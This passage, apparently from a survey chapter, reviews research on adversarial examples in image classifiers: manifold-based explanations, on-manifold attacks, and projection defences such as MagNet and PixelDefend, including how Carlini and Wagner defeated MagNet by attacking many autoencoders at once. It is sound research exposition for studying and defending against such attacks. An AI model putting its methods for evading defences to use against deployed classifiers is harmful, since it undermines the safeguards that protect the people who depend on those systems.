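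Random noise would also leave the surface at a steep angle, because the surface has far fewer dimensions than the image space. The search on FONTS kept the letter and typeface fixed, which left six numbers to adjust, while each image has 784 pixels. Only about 9% of the noise's length would lie along that surface, or about 25% for the 50-dimensional surface on EMNIST. The measurements therefore show that ordinary attacks do not favour natural variations of the image, but not that they favour the perpendicular direction more than random noise does.

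Both measurements also relied on information that a defender lacks. On FONTS, the search used the correct letter and typeface, and on EMNIST, the estimated surface passed through the clean image. Stutz and colleagues note that a defender therefore could not use the EMNIST measurement to detect attacks. The same limitation applies to repairing inputs, because a projection must find the right part of the manifold without that information.

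They also give a short argument for why gradient attacks should leave the manifold. Suppose the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, as it nearly is when a classifier is confident and correct throughout the neighbourhood. The gradient then has no tangential part and points straight off the manifold. An exact projection would be an excellent defence for this classifier, because it would remove the whole gradient. Real classifiers make mistakes on natural images, so their loss cannot be constant everywhere along the manifold.

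Stutz and colleagues tested small networks on simple images several years ago. Newer measurements provide less direct evidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of natural image classes in two ways. A method based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours gave about 20 for a class in CIFAR-10, the figure assumed in the earlier examples. Counting the directions in which the images vary substantially gave about 10.

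Salvatore and colleagues then examined the inputs that a standard network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise and changed it until the network reached that confidence. By the count of directions, these inputs occupied about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. The method accounts for some of this, because random noise already varies in every direction and small changes barely reduce that variation. But they also compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, which the noisy starting points alone would not explain. The space around the natural images therefore contains an enormous number of inputs that a network labels confidently, so an attacker has many off-manifold inputs to choose from.

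*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in vision-language models, which convert images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Adversarial images produced embeddings with more weight in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. However, the manifold here is a surface in the space of embeddings, and the attacker chooses the perturbation to move the embedding, so an unusual embedding doesn't show that the image itself is off the manifold of natural images.

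### Searching along a learned manifold

An attack that ignores the manifold will usually leave it, but an attacker who faces a projection defence has a reason to stay on it. So it matters whether on-manifold errors exist for real images. Stutz and colleagues gave a definition. An image x′ is an on-manifold adversarial example for a natural image x with label y if

f(x′) ≠ y, and p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′

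Here f is the classifier and p is the true distribution of the data. The classifier must mislabel x′ while y is still the most probable true label. The definition sets no limit on the distance between x and x′, so a misclassified picture of the same letter would qualify even if it looked quite different from x.

Nobody can calculate the data distribution p for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class and searched its latent vectors. They assumed that whatever the model for the digit 8 produced was still an 8. The search found images that fooled the classifier through recognisable changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. These were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

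They argue that these failures are ordinary generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new natural inputs. To test this, they varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on pictures of clothing, where the generative models were worse. If the argument is right, a better classifier would reduce on-manifold errors. The spheres are a reason for caution, because on-manifold errors persisted there at rates far too low for a test set to reveal.

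In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) changed the data to remove its mismatch with the generative model. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic images, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They then replaced each photograph with the most similar StyleGAN image they could find. Every image in the resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, lies exactly on StyleGAN's manifold.

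One classifier was trained normally and others were trained on adversarial examples. One attack changed pixel values by up to 4/255 and could move images off the manifold. The other changed StyleGAN's latent values by up to 0.02, which kept the images on the manifold. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
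| On pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| On both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training on one kind of attack gives little protection against the other. Training on both, which Lin and colleagues call dual manifold adversarial training, keeps most of the protection that each gives. It also helped against some attacks not used in training. Against artificial fog, for instance, accuracy was 31.78%, compared with 19.76% after training on pixel attacks alone.

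The 0.26% in the top row is the relevant figure for a projection defence, because an exact projection onto StyleGAN's manifold would not improve it.

StyleGAN's manifold differs from the manifold of photographs. The normally trained classifier, whose training images were all StyleGAN's versions of photographs, scored 67.21% on the original test photographs, 7.5 points lower than on StyleGAN's versions of them. A projection defence usually does the opposite, giving generated images to a classifier trained on photographs. In the published version of the work, Lin and colleagues used an extended set of latent vectors because it makes a given photograph easier to match. The larger set can also produce more images, some of which may not look natural.

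### Are on-manifold attacks stronger?

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reported that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network had 5.39% accuracy under an attack on the pixels and 3.41% under an attack on the latent vectors of a generative model. The difference was much larger for a network trained on pixel attacks, which had 50.18% accuracy under the pixel attack and 8.51% under the latent attack.

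The pattern doesn't hold on handwritten digits, where the pixel attack was stronger against a normally trained network, reducing accuracy to 3.92% compared with 10.74% for the latent attack. The ImageNet figures are almost identical to those of Lin and colleagues, whose settings Xiao and colleagues adopted, so they hardly count as independent evidence. The two attack budgets also have no common scale. On CIFAR-10 the attacker could change each pixel value by 8/255 or each latent vector by 0.1, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a latent attack can change the image a great deal.

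They removed this last problem in another experiment, which used a different approximation of the manifold. For each class, they calculated the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most and least. They gave the attacker the same Euclidean budget in either set of directions. Against a normally trained network on CIFAR-10, attacks limited to the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced accuracy to 12%, and those limited to the 500 of least variation reduced it to 22%. Attacks that could use any direction reduced it to 5.27%.

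This comparison is fairer, but 500 directions are far more than the 20 or so dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues measured. They also span a flat space, whereas the manifold is curved. Adding a mixture of common patterns to a photograph of a dog does not usually produce another plausible photograph of a dog, so many of these supposedly on-manifold attacks must leave the true manifold. The experiment shows that networks are vulnerable along the main directions of variation as well as the minor ones, but it gives a poor estimate of how many errors lie on the manifold.

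Xiao and colleagues suggest why training on pixel attacks neglects the directions in which the data vary most. In a simplified model with Gaussian classes, a change of fixed length does the most damage in the directions where the data vary least. An attacker limited only by the length of the change therefore chooses those directions, so the defender's training examples come from them too.

*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) stays near the data without a learned generator by estimating each class manifold directly from the training images. The method links similar images in a graph and measures each distance relative to the local spacing, so it can handle both dense and sparse regions. The smoothest functions on the graph serve as coordinates, and an interpolation formula extends them to images outside the training set. Mahler and colleagues used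 these coordinates to project an attacked image back onto its class manifold and find images there that still fooled the classifier. The method avoids the peculiarities of a neural generator, but it still needs enough training images to estimate the manifold.

### Checking the label

Each of these searches depends on the true label staying the same. For real images, the researchers relied on a small latent change or a generator for a single class, but neither guarantees that the label is preserved. *NatADiff* (2025) shows how the label can become doubtful. Its attack uses a diffusion model to make adversarial images and steers them towards the region where two classes meet. In plots of image features for 12 pairs of classes, the adversarial images clustered between the real images of the two classes. Their positions are only suggestive, because such two-dimensional plots distort distances.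 Still, people may also label an image between two classes differently.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided the difficulty by using artificial images whose labels a program can compute. Each image in their Squiggles datasets is 60 by 60 pixels and shows a curve drawn through 100 points. The classifier decides whether the curve crosses itself. After every attack on the latent vector that generates the curve, they recomputed the label from the altered points.

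After training on about 66 million of these images, a ResNet-34 (a standard image network) classified 98.75% of test images correctly. The most effective latent attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Adversarial pixel perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced it to 12.86%.

Beyond a certain size, larger latent attacks were less effective. They often turned a crossing curve into one that did not cross, or the reverse, and the new curve could be easier to classify than the original. An evaluation that kept the original labels would have counted many correct classifications of these new curves as successful attacks.

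The ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard images. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each latent vector would have to move before the true label changed. For 53% of the misclassified test images, this estimate was within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 6% of all test images. The errors that the latent attack found also tended to be closer than average to a change of label, and they looked ambiguous to people. The pixel attack succeeded on both easy and hard images.

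To estimate how much of the accuracy loss came from leaving the manifold, Kindermans and Staats trained another network on images with added Gaussian noise, so that its training data surrounded the original surface. Under the same pixel attack, accuracy rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The error rate therefore fell from about 87% to 7%, and they attribute this reduction, 92% of the successful attacks, to leaving the manifold. The estimate is indirect, because training with noise improves the classifier around the data but does not separate the on-manifold part of each attack from the rest.

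They do not expect noise training to work as well on photographs. It protected much less in tests by Ford and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even with squiggles, it became somewhat less effective at higher resolution. The noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52% on images of 120 by 120 pixels with a perturbation twice as long, which keeps the change per pixel the same.

### What remains after an exact projection

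The sharpest contrast is between Squiggles and OM-ImageNet. Both attacks stay exactly on a known manifold, yet accuracy under attack is 94.8% on Squiggles and 0.26% on OM-ImageNet. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. The Squiggles network had nearly a thousand times as many training images, for a task with two classes. When Kindermans and Staats trained it on only about 33,000 images, even its accuracy without an attack fell to 89.35%.

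StyleGAN's manifold may also contain images unlike any photograph, which a classifier has had no chance to learn. Lin and colleagues also could not compute the true label of an altered image. A classifier therefore probably does better on the true manifold than the 0.26% suggests. Results on photographs are likely to be worse than the result on squiggles, because nobody has unlimited, perfectly labelled photographs to train on.

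An exact projection can remove only off-manifold errors. After a perturbation of length e, it returns a point at most 2e from the clean image, so the attacker cannot reach on-manifold errors further away than that. The latent attacks of Lin and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues set no limit on pixel distance, so their success rates may include many errors that an attacker could not reach through a projection. A defender would need to know how many natural images have an on-manifold error within 2e, which latent success rates do not measure.

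Projection can also fail where classes touch. The loop in a squiggle can shrink until the curve no longer crosses itself, so the two classes share a boundary on one continuous manifold. The separation guarantee doesn't apply near that boundary, and a projection there can return a curve of the wrong class. Kindermans and Staats criticise Gilmer et al. and Stutz et al. for assuming separate class manifolds, when even a handwritten 1 and 7 can be indistinguishable.

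Even so, they regard the off-manifold explanation as largely sound. They attribute the poor record of PixelDefend and Defense-GAN to a practical problem, that "learning a high quality data manifold is incredibly difficult." Their results support this view for squiggles, where few errors remain on the manifold. It is harder to accept as a full explanation for photographs, because even after a perfect projection, the classifier would still get an unknown number of natural-looking images wrong.

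## Why classifiers fail away from the data

Training corrects a classifier only on its training images, which lie on or near the data manifold, so the classifier can be wrong elsewhere. This does not explain why its errors lie so close to almost every natural image. Rival explanations differ on whether attackers exploit meaningless directions or real patterns in the data. A defence that projects inputs back onto the manifold is much more likely to work if the directions are meaningless.

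### Tilted boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the number of input dimensions. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who shifts each of n pixels by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, increases the sum by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The change grows with n even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

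In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) replied that the sum for the unaltered image also grows with n, so the ratio between the two sums stays the same. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, added slight noise to both versions and trained a linear classifier on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations that fooled them looked equally strong, although the larger images had about fifty times as many dimensions.

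One explanation is geometric. Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal sheet, with one class on the left and the other on the right, and the classifier separates them with a vertical wall. If the wall is tilted about the line where it meets the sheet until it is almost horizontal, it still crosses the sheet along the same line, so every data point keeps its label. But the wall now passes just above the points on one side and just below those on the other, so a small vertical push can carry a point through it. Tilting the wall from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ away from the vertical multiplies every point's distance to it by cos θ₂ / cos θ₁.

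Real data are not perfectly flat, so tilting changes some labels. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance v₁ across the original wall and v₂ in the vertical direction. The fraction of points that change label is then

(1/π) · [arctan(√(v₂/v₁) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) · tan θ₁)]

With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 10⁻⁶, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° brings a typical point about six times closer to it. The tilt changes only 0.2% of the labels, so it would hardly affect accuracy on a test set.

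Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines on the 3s and 7s with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting individual training examples too closely. They measured the angle between each machine's boundary and the boundary of a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. The angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with weak regularisation. At the weak end of the regularisation range, the classifier relied increasingly on directions in which the images vary little, its test error rose, and the perturbations that fooled it became faint and noise-like.

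In an extreme case, a classifier trained on data rescaled to have the same variance in every direction had a test error of only 1.5%, but changing an input by a distance of around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it.

The proof covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin hypothesise that deep networks behave similarly. Their classifiers also never tilted along directions in which the training images do not vary at all, because a support vector machine builds its boundary from a weighted combination of those images.

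A neural network can respond to changes in directions where every training image is zero, because its weights start at random. In a fully connected first layer, each training step adds multiples of the training images to the weights. The weights in those directions therefore keep their random starting values, unless the training method also shrinks all weights, and training on the images does not correct the network's response.

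*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance. This would explain why, in the same work, attacks on adversarially trained networks end closer to the image manifold, and closer still when the training used stronger attacks.

### Counting the directions off the surface

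Khoury and Hadfield-Menell emphasise codimension, the ambient dimension D minus the manifold's intrinsic dimension d. To resist every perturbation of length up to ε, a classifier must be correct throughout the tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube is D-dimensional, although the manifold is only d-dimensional. As the codimension grows, there are more directions away from the manifold in which the classifier can go wrong.

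Adversarial training does not easily fill the gap. At best, it makes the classifier correct in balls of radius ε around the n training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that these balls cover at most a fraction of the tube of order

(2π / (D − d))^(d/2) · εᵈ · n / V

where V is the d-dimensional volume of the manifold. With d = 20, multiplying the codimension by ten lowers this bound by a factor of ten billion.

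Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the idea on two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. Networks given standard training became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose. They also measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal directions, which lead straight off the circle. The last column of the table gives the share expected if the perturbations pointed in random directions.

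| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of the normal directions | Expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | about 41% |
| 100 | 96% | about 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99% |

When there are few normal directions, the attack's perturbations clearly point along them more often than random ones would. In codimension 500, a random perturbation would be perpendicular to the manifold at least as often as the attack's, so the angle no longer gives us any information about the attack.

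Codimension can be only part of the explanation, because a nearest-neighbour classifier remained almost perfectly accurate on the same adversarial examples at every codimension. Those examples were designed to fool the networks, but the sampling theorem described earlier also guarantees that a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust when the training points are dense enough. The extra directions are therefore dangerous only if the learned boundary bends towards the data along them. Errors close to the data can also occur at low codimension, as Gilmer and colleagues found on spheres of codimension 1.

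Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits are weaker counterevidence. The enlarged images had far more dimensions and were no easier to attack, but the added noise made the data vary in every direction.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain why a network's decision boundary might come so close to the data. The boundary starts in a random position. Where it passes above the manifold, the network gives all the images below it the same label, which is wrong for some of them. Training pulls the boundary down towards the misclassified images and doesn't move it near the others. Where the boundary passes below the manifold, training pulls it up in the same way. Most of the movement is therefore towards the manifold, and the boundary soon clings to it.

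In the slower phase that follows, training forms shallow dimples in the boundary so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The dimples can stay shallow because the network's confidence changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the data manifold. This steepness lets the network classify the training images confidently without bending the boundary sharply between them, but it also lets a tiny perpendicular push change the label.

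Both phases are easy to see in small networks trained on points along a line in the plane or on a flat sheet in three dimensions. For a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from the test images to the boundary dropped in the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated. The drop is what Shamir and colleagues' model predicts, but they note that in so many dimensions, the untrained network's boundary was already quite close to the images. Clinging therefore explains less of how close the boundary ends up.

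They also trained autoencoders on images and used the surface of possible outputs as the manifold. The table compares the full length of a typical adversarial perturbation with the length of its part along this surface. It also shows how far an attack restricted to the surface had to travel, relative to an unrestricted one.

| Dataset | Dimensions of the surface | Full length ÷ on-manifold length | Same ratio for random noise | On-manifold distance ÷ unrestricted distance |
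|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the attacks had a smaller component along the surface than random noise would. On digits, that component was almost twice as large as for noise. The on-manifold part produced just 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the network's scores on the three datasets. If the network is nearly linear over such short distances, this share should be about the square of the on-manifold share of the length, or 7%, 3% and 3%. The measured shares are close to these, so they are mostly the same measurement in another form and add little support for the model.

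The estimated surface is also approximate. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder covered only aeroplanes and cars, and its reconstructions were an average Euclidean distance of 7.88 from the originals.

On CIFAR-10, an unrestricted attack moved an image by an L2 distance of about 0.3 on average, while an on-manifold attack moved it by 1.87. If the estimated manifold were accurate, projecting inputs exactly onto it would force a typical attack far beyond the usual L2 budget of 0.5, without any change to the classifier.

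### Perturbations as features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) gives a different explanation, attributing adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label well in natural data, but people do not notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. Using them improves accuracy, so a classifier trained only for accuracy tends to rely on them. An attack replaces the non-robust features of the true class with those of another class.

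Their best-known experiment goes as follows, in the two-class version that Shamir and colleagues describe:

1. Train a network to tell cats from guacamole.
2. Use it to turn every training picture into an adversarial example of the opposite class.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures alone, with the labels that the first network now gives them.

To a person, every label in the new training set is wrong, since pictures of cats are labelled "guacamole" and pictures of guacamole are labelled "cat". Yet the new network classifies ordinary test pictures accurately. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the correct label in natural pictures.

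Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in which the attack pushes all the cats off the manifold in one direction and all the guacamole in the other. A new boundary that separates the two displaced groups ends up close to the old boundary, so the new network gives much the same answers as the old one without any special features. They consider the two explanations compatible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful, and notes that the datasets used to study them contain features extracted from models trained with labels. Good accuracy on such data could partly reflect information carried over from those models.

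The features account is a problem for defences that restore the input. A pattern that predicts the label must vary across natural images, so changing it can move an image along the manifold, where projection has nothing to correct. A generative model that reproduces natural images faithfully would also reproduce these patterns, including ones the attacker has inserted. A cruder model might blur them away, but it would do the same to ordinary images, removing information the classifier relies on. The defender could train a new classifier on repaired images, but would then lose one of the main advantages of repair, that it works with a classifier already in use.

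The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because low-variance directions can still be informative. In the experiments on 3s and 7s, accuracy peaked below the strongest regularisation. Some tilt into less variable directions improved accuracy, and only further tilt was harmful. But a direction in which natural images do not vary at all is useless for prediction. Exact projection should therefore remove perturbations in these zero-variance directions without reducing accuracy, whereas removing informative low-variance directions would reduce it.

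### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues start from the network instead of the data. Their name for the region that a network confidently assigns to a class c is its perceptual manifold:

{x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

To turn random noise into a sample from this set, they repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases log p(c | x), clip the pixel values to the allowed range, and stop once the confidence passes 0.9.

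Their count of directions is the participation ratio, which uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The ratio is 20 if 20 of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, and 3,072 if all 3,072 are equal. It can be lower than the intrinsic dimension when a few directions account for most of the variance.

Their other method uses the distances r₁ and r₂ between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value μ is μ⁻ᵈ. With d = 20, for example, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first for about 15% of the samples. With d = 500, this practically never happens. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with d, and with fewer samples it underestimates d.

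On CIFAR-10, the standard network had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. Its nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 500, compared with about 20 for the images. The network had 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard network's participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for a class of natural images.

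Salvatore and colleagues found the same mismatch in CLIP, a vision-language model that scores the similarity between image and text embeddings. They sampled images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to the prompt, although a natural picture of a cat scores only about 0.3 against a prompt such as "an image of a cat". At full resolution, the samples' dimension was above 135,000 by participation ratio and at least 3,450 by the nearest-neighbour estimate, compared with about 20 and 45 for the natural images. A prompt of random letters gave nearly the same dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", and all the samples looked like noise.

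A neural network's confidence changes continuously with the input, so if an image scores above 0.9, every image close enough to it does too. Strictly speaking, any region of such images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples vary across those dimensions. Because the samples start as noise, the figure of 3,060 means that the search reached a confident label before it had made their variation noticeably less even. The result for the meaningless prompt fits this reading. It is still striking that a search from almost any noise image can reach almost any class with a small change.

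### Does high dimension cause the fragility?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a higher-dimensional region fills more of image space, so every image is closer to it. They make the argument precise for an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

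where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The formula follows from the difference between two random points in the unit cube, which has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, the whole difference counts. In the other d directions, the difference has a typical length of √(d/6), and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts.

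For D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ellipsoids whose radii are chosen to match the estimated volume of a real network's region. A perturbation within the 8/255 budget has a squared length of at most about 3, so even the closest case in the toy model is much farther away than an attacker can move the input.

The region's size matters as much as its dimension. By the same formula, a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions would still be at a squared distance of about 468. The model shows how high dimension can bring a large region closer, but it does not account for the usual size of adversarial perturbations.

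The evidence from real networks is a correlation across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks tended to have lower-dimensional regions that were also further from random noise, although none had been trained to reduce the dimension. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150, many times the figures for natural images. A few classes had lower values, and some of their samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

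Other details make a causal reading harder to accept. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, so a network can be considerably robust while a class still fills nearly every direction. Robust networks also rarely reach the fixed confidence threshold. They are usually only 60% to 70% confident about the test images they classify correctly, so a typical natural cat lies outside a robust network's region for cats. The search must push the noise further to reach the threshold, and this alone could flatten the samples and increase the distance travelled.

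Adversarial training could also both lower the dimension and improve robustness by making the network respond less to any small change. To test whether lowering the dimension itself improves robustness, researchers would have to lower it by other means.

The nearest-neighbour estimates for the networks are lower bounds, and they kept rising with the sample size up to a million samples. The true gap between the networks and natural images can therefore only be wider. The rise also makes the exact figures less useful for comparing networks, although the networks ranked in the same order at every sample size.

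### How accurate the return must be

The evidence suggests that close to almost every natural image there is an input that the network mislabels and that an attacker can find. It does not suggest that nearly every direction off the data leads to a nearby error, because random noise fools networks much less easily than an attack does.

A projection defence needs to be very accurate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Shamir and colleagues, a change of length 0.3 was enough on average to alter the classifier's label. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is about 1.4 steps per value on the scale from 0 to 255. A repaired image that differs from the right one by this much would look perfect to a person, but the classifier could still mislabel it.

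Whether it does depends on the direction of the error. If the autoencoder's average error of 7.88 were in a random direction, it would typically move an image only about 0.14 towards any particular part of the boundary, nearly half the distance to it. But an attacker can search for an input whose repair error points straight at the boundary.

A classifier can tolerate a less accurate projection if its decision boundaries are farther from the data. If a network is robust to changes of 8/255 on a given natural image, each pixel value in the projected version can differ from the original by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale without changing the predicted label. Standard networks usually have no such margin, so a defence that uses one depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the projection.

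## MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Three defences from 2017 and 2018 applied projection to ordinary classifiers. Each used a different kind of generative model, and its paper reported high accuracy under attack. Much of that accuracy disappeared when other researchers attacked the defence and the classifier together.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen give two reasons why a classifier mislabels an adversarial example. If the input is far from the data manifold, the classifier can't refuse it and has to return some label. If the input is close to the manifold, the classifier may simply generalise badly there. MagNet has detectors for distant inputs and a reformer for nearby ones. Both use autoencoders trained only on natural images, and A(x) is an autoencoder's output for the input x. An input goes through three steps:

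1. A detector measures the reconstruction error |x − A(x)|, which stands in for the distance to the manifold, and rejects the input if the error exceeds a threshold.
2. Another detector compares the classifier's probabilities for x with those for A(x), and rejects the input if they differ too much. It can catch perturbations that barely raise the reconstruction error but still change the label.
3. The reformer replaces any remaining input with A(x), and the classifier labels the result.

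On handwritten digits, Meng and Chen used only reconstruction-error detectors and set each detector's threshold to reject at most 0.1% of natural validation images. MagNet reduced clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on digits and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Against ten attacks on each dataset, its accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% on digits and from 76.3% to 100% on CIFAR-10.

These scores count a rejection as a success, which is how MagNet could score 99.9% against one attack on CIFAR-10 while handling only 86.8% of natural images correctly. The attacks also targeted the undefended classifier, which assumes that the attacker doesn't know about MagNet.

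MagNet's autoencoders were very small. The one for CIFAR-10 had three convolutional layers and never reduced the image's resolution. The narrowest layer of the reformer for digits held 588 numbers, compared with 784 pixels in the image. Neither network compressed images to anywhere near the 10 to 20 dimensions that researchers have measured for natural classes, so they probably worked more like mild smoothing filters than like projections onto a low-dimensional manifold.

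Meng and Chen also tested an attacker who knew the reformer's parameters, and accuracy fell to zero. They concluded that such an attacker is very hard to stop, and proposed a weaker "graybox" attacker who knows everything about the defence except its parameters. Borrowing the idea of a secret key from cryptography, they trained eight autoencoders A₁, …, A₈ together and picked one at random for use. The training loss was

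Σ MSE(x, Aᵢ(x)) − α · Σ MSE(Aᵢ(x), Ā(x))

where MSE is the mean squared error and Ā(x) is the average of the eight outputs. The second term rewards the autoencoders for disagreeing with one another.

On CIFAR-10, an attack computed for one autoencoder almost always succeeded when MagNet used the same one, but accuracy stayed above 90% when it used another. When MagNet chose among its eight autoencoders at random, accuracy was about 81%. This is roughly seven eighths of 92.5%, so the figure mostly reflects the seven-in-eight chance that the attacker guessed wrong. Meng and Chen did not test an attack on all eight autoencoders at once. Their attack also stopped as soon as it crossed the decision boundary, and examples that barely cross it tend to transfer poorly to other networks.

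Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested the stronger attack. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a single perturbation that would fool the classifier through all of them and pass their detectors. To leave a margin for error, they made these detectors stricter than the defender's. They then tested the resulting images on a copy of MagNet with 16 autoencoders that the attack had not used.

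The attack succeeded 99% of the time on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet raised the average L2 length of the perturbation from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The average CIFAR-10 perturbation was still within the usual budget of 0.5, even though each had to produce a wrong label chosen at random, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

The defence fails because autoencoders trained on the same images for the same task behave similarly, so an attacker who fools 32 of them will usually fool the next one too. In cryptography, by contrast, a wrong key reveals almost nothing about what the right key would do.

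Samangouei and colleagues also measured low accuracy for MagNet, 2% to 4% on digits, against an attacker with full knowledge. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examined another weakness of MagNet, to attacks that keep the sum of the absolute pixel changes small.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence whose repair network learns from adversarial examples as well as natural ones. Their attack included the repair step in its calculation and succeeded every time. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before the repair and 5.8 after it, so the attack had made the repair network enlarge the perturbation. An exact projection onto the manifold can also increase this distance, up to double, so the increase alone doesn't show that the network had learned the wrong manifold.

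### PixelDefend

PixelDefend replaces the autoencoder with a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. The probability it gives to an image X is a product with one factor for each pixel:

p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Song and colleagues first used this model to test whether adversarial images look natural. They ranked each new image among the N training images by probability. If T training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is

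p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

For example, if a new image is at least as probable as only 500 of 50,000 training images, its p-value is about 0.01. Natural test images should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and on CIFAR-10 they nearly did. With changes of up to 8/255, the cruder attacks produced adversarial images whose p-values were concentrated near zero. Attacks designed to make the smallest possible change shifted the p-values less, but still clearly.

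Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they lie where training images are rare. In their control experiment, however, random noise of up to 8/255 also made images very improbable, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92% to 87%. Low probability alone therefore isn't enough to cause a mistake. Their test also readily detects changes that make an image less probable but not those that make it more probable, so an attacker who keeps the probability high could escape it.

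To repair an image, PixelDefend looks for the most probable image X* within a fixed distance of the input X:

maximise p(X*) subject to |X* − X| ≤ ε_defend for every colour value

Nobody can solve this exactly. A standard gradient-based optimiser usually ended at an even less probable image, because the probability changes so irregularly from point to point. Song and colleagues used a greedy method instead:

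1. Start with the top left pixel and go through the image row by row.
2. For each colour value, consider only the values within ε_defend of the original.
3. Compute the probability of each, given the values chosen so far.
4. Choose the most probable one and move on.

PixelDefend never changes a pixel after setting it, even if the chosen value makes later pixels improbable. Its outputs were more probable than the attacked images but less probable than clean ones.

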